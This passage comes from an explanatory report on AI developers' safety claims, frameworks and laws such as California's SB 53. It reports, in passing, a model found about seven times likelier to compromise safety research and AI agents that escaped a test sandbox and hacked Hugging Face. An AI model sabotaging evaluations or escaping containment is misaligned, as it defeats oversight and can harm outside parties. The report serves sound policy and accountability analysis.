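| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |

Google's scores of 77% and 20% can both be fair because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues required some public evidence that a company had acted on a broad promise, while Stelling and colleagues required precise commitments of the kind a nuclear operator might make. A hospital would be wrong to read either score as the probability that one of Google's safety claims is true.

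### What a headline can leave out

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute whose AI safety centre also tests models, compared Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how openly the companies reported their tests and whether anyone else could verify the results, but gave no marks. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the comparison.

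Outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal test software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets, or settings that the public could not use. Simula found similar problems at the other two companies. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

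The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic's card and found it about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the model's level of misaligned behaviour "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both statements could be true, because the announcement summarised a broad automated assessment and the institute looked at a narrower set of tasks. A sevenfold increase could also mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. But anyone who read only the announcement would have missed the increase. Simula considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed, and reported comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

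This is a mild form of selective disclosure, because anyone who read the card could find the bad result. A company can also leave bad results out. Suppose the maker of the pharmacy telephone assistant ran five trials of 10,000 calls each, using different scripts, and the assistant gave 2, 9, 14, 30 and 51 wrong doses. If the company published only the first trial and claimed a rate below one in a thousand, everything it reported about that trial would be true, but the rate across all five would be 2.1 in a thousand. None of the four groups would have noticed, because they worked from published documents, which would not have mentioned the other trials.

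Disclosure is valuable mainly because it lets careful readers question how a figure was produced. If the maker had published its rule for replacing poor recordings, such a reader might have noticed the rule and asked about it. The maker would also have earned excellent marks for disclosure, even though its original figure would still have been wrong.

Critics use "safetywashing" for publicity that makes a company or product seem safer than the evidence warrants. A Future of Life Institute reviewer applied it to companies that promote their product as safer than its rivals when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The charge can be fair even if every published figure is accurate. It also implies a motive, which documents alone rarely establish. An honest communications team cheerfully summarizing a 300-page card might produce much the same announcement as a cynical one.

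Outsiders can check a firm's claims by rerunning its tests, but this can be hard. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, Anthropic's programming tool passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who did not search the logs could have credited Fable with Opus's answers. Those who connected to Fable directly got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to count it as a failure. Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so testers without special access could not examine it.

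Anthropic had also introduced a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced work without notifying the user. A tester who ran into it would have underestimated the model's abilities. Anthropic later replaced it with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, and recorded the change in the card's list of corrections.

### A promise with no number in it

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computing time on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* promised a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks developers' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published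 such an assessment.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the watchdog's account. A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and said that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described the new model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's results.

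Google's first answer therefore seems to have been wrong. The spokesperson may not have known which model Deep Think was using, like the press officer in Hyska's drug company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected the statement and then said that the increase in capability did not strictly trigger the framework's requirement.

Google's view has some merit, since giving a model more time to think does not obviously make it a new model. If developers tested every model with a generous computing budget and good supporting software, they would already know roughly what a mode like Deep Think could do. Mowshowitz makes this argument in his post but adds that such a large jump makes more sense now that Deep Think turns out to have been running on 3.1 Pro. Still, going from 31% to 85% is a material increase in performance in ordinary English.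 Google had also published a separate model card for an earlier version of Deep Think in August 2025, so readers had some reason to expect another.

Google's better defence is that it promised to carry out an assessment, not to publish one. It says it ran extra evaluations, and nobody outside the company can show that these fell short of what the framework required. The words "meaningful" and "material" are not defined numerically, and Google decides what they mean. OpenAI similarly called its own wording ambiguous when critics said it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required.

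A promise is easier to test when it includes a number. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The reply is weak, because a dishonest model can do plenty of harm while writing software, but the only dispute was whether the limit covered coding models. A score that meets the limit can still be hard to interpret. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, and outsiders can't tell whether the company had made the model more honest in general or only better at the test.

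Google, by contrast, has made one of its thresholds harder for outsiders to check. Version 2.0 of its framework defined the threshold partly by whether AI was substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0, from September 2025, compared progress only with "historical rates". Under that wording, if an outsider showed that research at Google had doubled in speed, Google could reply that it did not consider this substantial. The company may have had a good reason for the change, such as finding the old measure unworkable, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for it. Google updated the framework again in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as better overall, but still dependent on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability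 to outsiders.

### When a company withdraws its promise

Once a company withdraws a commitment, it can no longer break it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to put specified safeguards in place if a model reached specified levels of ability, and to pause if it could not. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute describes the new position as a commitment to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do.

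The old promise was less absolute than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that version 2.2 already said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The new version also keeps much of the old one. The institute's reviewers still thought it the most detailed framework in the industry, and gave it credit for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But the default has changed, because Anthropic no longer has to justify continuing without the required safeguards, and somebody has to persuade it to stop instead.

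Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding a dangerous ability could halt the company's work while its rivals carried on, everyone involved had a reason to hope the tests would find nothing. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

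Karnofsky's argument is stronger than Kaplan's because it concerns the truth of Anthropic's safety claims as well as the company's competitive position. In the deterrence model described earlier, a promise to pause raises V, the gain from calling an unsafe model safe. Removing the promise could therefore make the company's test results more trustworthy. But a developer would still have some incentive to call an unsafe model safe, because finding a dangerous ability may force it to delay a profitable release or pay for better safeguards.

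Critics draw a different conclusion from the same facts. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for huge training runs would not accept the lost returns. If they were right, outsiders should not have relied heavily on the promise even while it was in force. Gallagher argues that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that companies should not write the standards they are judged by. One of the institute's reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

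The critics have the better remedy. If commercial pressure can distort a company's judgement of its own models, someone outside the company should make or check that judgement, and the same rules should apply to its rivals. Anthropic could not have arranged that alone, however, and its decision looks less unusual beside its competitors'. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

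Anthropic explained itself at length. The explanation lets outsiders dispute its reasons, but does little for anyone who had already relied on the promise, such as an engineer who took a job there because of it or a legislator who decided a law could wait. A developer could protect such people by announcing changes in advance and keeping the old terms for any model already in training.

### A claim that outsiders can check

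If a company says only that "our assistant is safe for pharmacies," critics have almost nothing to test. The company could instead write: "On 3 March 2026 we tested version 2.1 on 10,000 staged calls, using the scripts published here. It gave a wrong dose in 2 calls with the filter on and in 140 with it off. We will withdraw it if the rate in real use goes above one in a thousand." This could still be false, but a pharmacy could check it by rerunning the scripts and counting wrong doses in real use.

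The version number matters because without it a company can answer a question about a new model with the tests of an old one, as Google did at first with Deep Think. The method matters because a score means little if readers don't know what the model had to do or how hard the testers tried to make it fail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had some safety information. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying how anyone had tested it or in what conditions its safeguards failed.

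When a claim includes a threshold, everyone knows in advance which result would count against the claim. The threshold works best if the company also states which products it covers, so that nobody has to argue afterwards about whether a coding model is exempt.

Results before and after safeguards measure different things. The 140 wrong doses show how much the assistant depends on its filter, and so how bad things could get if the filter broke or a caller found a way around it. The figure of 2 is how many wrong doses callers would receive if everything worked. Some frontier developers already test versions of their models trained to help with any request, which lets them estimate the danger without refusals. Testers who wanted to measure Fable 5 itself had to separate its answers from those of the older model that responded in its place.

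A date lets readers check whether testing came before release. Google told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a model card was on the way, but a week later it had still not published one. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has disclosed that its staff used a model broadly before outside testers finished their work on it. Corrections need dates too. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 lists the changes it made two days after publication, including a correction to the setting at which the model had performed best on one test. If the maker of the pharmacy assistant kept a list like that, a pharmacist could see whether the error rate on the website came from before or after last week's update.

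## Which AI laws make developers answer for their safety claims?

Google had no legal duty to answer the Midas Project's questions about Deep Think. But six weeks before that update, a California law took effect that requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework or for making misleading statements about the most serious risks.

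The law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier, stricter bill in 2024. An analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the old one. Anthropic supported SB 53, and several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

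### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which it defines as firms that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

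The law does not cover the maker of the pharmacy telephone assistant, because that company has not trained a model of that size. Even if a frontier developer had built the assistant, the law would not cover a false claim about its error rate for medicines, because that is not a statement about catastrophic risk. The pharmacies would have to rely on their contract or on general consumer law.

### What developers have to publish

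A large frontier developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

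The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. A developer that now published the card weeks after releasing a frontier model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would risk a penalty.

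Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later compare the full version with what the developer told the public.

A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only inside the company. It sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The change matters because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside the company hears of it.

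### False and misleading statements

SB 53 bans frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their safety frameworks. The law covers statements made outside formal documents, so a chief executive's remark in an interview could break it.

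The ban covers misleading statements, so it is broader than most philosophical definitions of lying. In Marsili's example, an e-cigarette company did not lie when it advertised safe smoke without mentioning the exploding battery. A frontier developer that hid a catastrophic risk in the same way could break the law.

There is an exception for a statement that the developer made both in good faith and reasonably in the circumstances. Hormio's fossil fuel directors sincerely disbelieved their own scientists, so they might pass the good-faith test, but they would struggle with the reasonableness test. So would the fictional BP that called its chemicals safe without checking. A developer that tested a model carefully and found no dangerous ability would probably be protected, even if the model turned out to have hidden one. The protection would be much weaker if an evaluator had warned that the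 model seemed to recognise the tests and the developer left the warning out.

Legislators added the exception to answer the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The exception is sensible, since penalties for honest mistakes encourage vaguer claims. But nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable test for a risk such as loss of control, so a developer has a lot of room to argue that its own test was good enough.

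A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. By the deterrence calculation earlier in the report, a $1 million penalty deters profitable lies only if investigators catch almost all of them. The total could be higher, because the limit applies to each violation and the Act doesn't explain how to count violations. One misleading sentence that appears in a system card, a blog post and an interview might count as one violation or three.

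Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a hospital that relied on a false statement can't use SB 53 to recover its losses. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. The ban on misleading statements covers smaller ones too, but the Act sets no fine for them if they break it.

### When a promise becomes a duty

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its safety framework risked bad publicity and perhaps a claim under general consumer law. Now a large frontier developer can owe a penalty for failing to follow its framework, and the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed or deceived. Good faith is no defence to this failure, because the good-faith exception covers only statements.

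This gives developers a reason to promise less, because specific commitments are more useful than vague ones but carry more legal risk. Suppose one firm commits to delay any model that scores above 20% on a test of weapons knowledge, and another commits to take "appropriate measures" if it finds a serious risk. If both release a model that scores 30%, the first has plainly broken its framework, but the second can say that it considered the score and thought its measures appropriate.

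Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding protections attached to them. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. OpenAI also published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 and kept the older *Preparedness Framework*.

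Having two documents has some merit. If every sentence of a detailed policy could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers might cut most of it, and the public would learn less. But readers may not realise that the company can ignore the more impressive document with little legal risk.

A company's voluntary policy can still fall under the law even if the company has a separate legal document. If Anthropic falsely stated in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it was using some protection against catastrophic risk, the ban on misleading statements would apply. A critic could also argue that the policy fits SB 53's definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a court agreed, Anthropic would have to follow both documents.

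SB 53 limits the incentive for developers to promise less, but does not remove it. A developer has to address all ten subjects in its framework and publish a report with each model. If it drops a promise, it has to publish the change and justify it. But the law sets no minimum standard for what the framework promises, and a vague answer on each subject may be enough. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have taken effect in 2030.

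Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher quotes, considers the lack of prescribed standards a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but she doesn't want to leave them to the companies. She would prefer something like American accounting, where an expert body writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. This answers Ball's objection fairly well, since an expert body can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. But no such body exists for AI yet, and it would probably have to recruit from the companies it was writing rules for.

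### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. As Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

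OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

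Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could hardly be sure that the new one fell short.

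One of two possible charges is that OpenAI misled people about following its framework. Gallagher notes that OpenAI said in the card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. A reader who stopped at the introduction would have got the wrong idea. But OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the same document, which would help it argue that it had acted in good faith.

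The other charge is that OpenAI failed to follow the framework, regardless of what the company said about its compliance. This charge depends on what the framework required, and a sincere misreading would be no excuse. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 does not require judges to read safety frameworks that way, but it would be a good rule because it would give developers a reason to write clearly.

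OpenAI's explanation also came late. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. OpenAI could have added the words about autonomy before it had a model whose release depended on them. Instead, it clarified the rule in that model's system card, which invited the suspicion that it had chosen the reading that allowed the release.

California's Attorney General could settle the question by suing, but his office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By mid-November 2026, no authority had publicly ruled on the dispute.

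### The missing risk tiers

A later allegation is easier to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving it a tier from one to three for each risk. But the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

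OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach and described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular regulations.

That answer works reasonably well for cybersecurity, where OpenAI tested Astra and published a rating of Critical under the older framework, but less well for loss of control, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not assess, according to the Midas Project. If OpenAI privately gave Astra a tier for loss of control, SB 53 required it to publish at least a summary of the result. If OpenAI did not assign a tier, it apparently broke a commitment in its framework. OpenAI might still argue that a summary does not have to name the tier, or that discussion elsewhere in the card was enough.

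Outsiders don't need OpenAI's records to see that a tier is missing. But in the Codex dispute, they would have to establish both what an unclear sentence meant and how autonomous the model was. If the Attorney General wants a first case based on a developer's own framework, the missing tiers would be easier to prove.

### Employees who know that a claim is false

An employee who saw a bad result is the person most likely to know that the developer left it out of its system card. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act.

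The protection applies when the employee reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report about what they have done, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses.

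An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that their report probably contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps an evaluator whose manager starts criticizing her performance after she reports a problem, because the company has the records that would show what happened. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

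SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. Developers often use outside specialists to write and run tests, so the engineer who knows that a test was faulty may have no protection under SB 53. Employees whose jobs the law doesn't cover, such as those who write launch announcements, can still use California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and the European Union

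New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, reduced from the $10 million and $30 million that legislators originally allowed.

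The European Union gives its regulator more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

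| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must state | Their framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each model | Their framework, and serious incidents | How they assess and reduce the most serious risks; under the code, a framework and a report on each model |
| To whom | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use and incidents | The public and the state | Mainly the AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
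| Who verifies it | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can investigate | A new state office oversees developers; the Attorney General can sue | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models; under the code, usually outside evaluators too |
| Maximum cost of a false statement | 1 million dollars per violation | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for misleading information given in reply to an official request |

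Gallagher argues that all three systems leave both the content of the rules and the checking to the companies. That is largely true of California but too harsh on the European Union, whose regulator can examine a model itself and, since August 2026, impose large fines. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined 600 million euros for misleading the Commission.

The European system is weak in a different way, because its fine for misleading information covers replies to the regulator's official requests, not false claims in a launch announcement. The public also gets only a summary of what the AI Office sees, so a hospital in Lyon has to trust that the regulator has read the full report properly. A hospital in Los Angeles can read more of the evidence but has less reason to think anybody has checked it.

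### Federal moves against state laws

State AI laws may not last. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety, CBS News reports in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House proposals included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

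An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and recommendations to Congress have no legal force until Congress acts on them. But under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode it, as the White House asked, and didn't replace it, American developers' frameworks would become voluntary again.

The argument for a single federal law is that developers sell the same model in every state, and following fifty sets of rules would cost a lot without making the model safer. This is a good reason to replace state laws with a national standard, but not to remove them before that standard exists. In September 2026 the leaders of six large technology companies signed safety standards with Trump, but those standards are voluntary too.

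### What California has enforced

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. California's incident-reporting rules did not cover the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

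SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. An incident can also count without injury if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce that deception. KQED takes this exception to cover OpenAI's test. Someone could object that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, but they would still have to show that the models deceived the company.

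Wiener told KQED that the law was still strong, and that he had worked to produce a bill the governor would sign. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier legislation, later asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Whatever OpenAI's motives, requiring developers to report near misses would be a clear improvement. The state would learn about failures before they injured anyone, and would see whether developers' claims about containing their models were true.

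Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the attack anyway. When he subpoenaed OpenAI in September, his office, the California Department of Justice, said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The first page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

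Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own policies, and answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has cooperated constructively with his office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

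SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws intact, so Bonta could use older laws. SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty, while the older laws offer other remedies. Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

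## What happens when a safety claim is challenged as deceptive?

The older laws that Bonta is using apply to almost any business, including those that don't train frontier models. For example, a state attorney general could use one to sue the maker of the pharmacy telephone assistant for advertising a false error rate. Every American state has a consumer-protection law of this kind, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive business practices. Attorneys general have already used such laws to reach one settlement over an AI company's error rates and to bring several lawsuits against OpenAI. A developer that sells shares to the public must also follow separate rules about what it tells investors.

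### What counts as deception

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. Florida's similar test, which appears in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, covers any "representation, omission, or practice" that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment.

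Under the FTC's test, a regulator doesn't have to find a customer who believed the statement, and a true statement can be deceptive if it creates a false impression. The advertisement for the pharmacy assistant's filter was true, but it left out that the assistant can still confirm a wrong dose by saying "yes". It was not a lie by Marsili's definition. A regulator could still call it deceptive, because a reasonable pharmacist would conclude from it that callers can't get a wrong dose.

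The materiality requirement excludes trivial mistakes. If the firm had said its trial used forty scripts when it used thirty-nine, no pharmacy would have decided differently. But an error rate at least five times higher than the advertised one would matter to every pharmacy.

How much a firm must have known depends on the remedy the challenger seeks. In Florida, for instance, the state can collect a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation only if the firm knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

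| Type of claim | What the firm must have known | Who usually brings it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection order to stop | Nothing, if the statement was likely to mislead | Regulators and, in many states, consumers |
| Civil penalty in Florida | It knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive | The state |
| Fraud | It knew that the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true | Someone who relied on the statement and lost by it |
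| Securities fraud | It meant to deceive investors or, in most courts, was reckless | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| False statement in a share registration | Nothing, in the case of the company itself | Investors who bought the registered shares |

The product manager who published the pharmacy figure had no reason to doubt it, so the firm would have a good defence to a charge of fraud. A regulator could still make the firm withdraw the figure, and could argue for a penalty because somebody at the firm should have noticed that the trial contained no bad telephone lines. Deception law can therefore cover the careless claims that philosophers' definitions of lying leave out.

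### Facts and puffery

Courts don't treat a statement as a factual claim if it is puffery, meaning it is so vague or so obviously promotional that no reasonable person would rely on it. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is probably puffery, while "We tested version 2.1 on 10,000 staged calls" is a statement of fact that the firm's records could prove false.

Vague wording can give a company a lot of protection in court. Investors sued GitLab, which sells a software development platform, alleging that the company and three of its executives knowingly made false statements about its AI products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *Dolly v. GitLab Inc*, in 2025. Judge Eumi Lee found that many of the statements were either predictions or puffery, according to Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Beats Investor Lawsuit Over AI Demand Claims for Now*.

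According to a summary of the ruling by lawyers on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, the court considered "we feel good about our ability to compete", for example, too vague to give investors any particular impression of what the company's AI could do. GitLab's predictions were legally protected because the company had warned that they might turn out wrong.

But GitLab had also said it already offered 14 AI features, which anyone with access to the product could check. The investors' challenge to its factual statements failed for different reasons. They cited insiders who said the AI products did not match the company's public claims, but they did not identify any feature that fell short or show that the executives knew of any falsehood.

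Investors who challenge a safety claim as securities fraud normally can't demand internal documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. They have to say what was false before they can see the records that would prove it, so they usually depend on a leak, a whistleblower or a public failure.

Lee gave the GitLab investors another chance to make their case, according to Law360's *Dolly v. GitLab Inc. et al*. Bloomberg Law's *GitLab Shareholder Drops Suit Against Executives Over AI Demand* (2026) reports that the lead investor had agreed to drop the suit by January 2026. Nobody established in court whether GitLab's AI worked as advertised.

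Safety claims may be easier to challenge when they use technical language. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a case about vehicles that could supposedly drive without human input. The court allowed a challenge to statements that used technical terms, but not to plain-English statements with essentially the same meaning. According to Cooley, judges are more likely to let a challenge continue when they doubt they have the expertise to assess a specialised term at an early stage.

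If other courts do the same, a system card will carry more legal risk than a launch announcement, although the card is far more useful to readers. Cooley also points out how much the words "we believe" mattered in the GitLab decision. Such phrases are fair when a developer is reporting a judgement, such as that the remaining risk is low. They shouldn't protect a reported result from challenge, because a statement like "We believe the assistant gave two wrong doses in 10,000 calls" still gives a count that is either right or wrong.

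### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

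In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with the company under the state's consumer-protection law. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the investigation found the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety.

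A rate this low is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted. Pieces said that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. If the rate referred to whole summaries, fewer than 54 in 5.4 million would contain a severe error. If it referred to sentences, and a typical summary had twenty of them, there could be as many as 1,080 severe errors. The figure also depends on the meaning of "severe". Leaving out a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, while giving her age as 61 instead of 60 may do no harm.

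Proving such a rate also requires a large sample. A tester who checked 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and found no severe errors could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. If she checked only 3,000 and found none, she could rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000.

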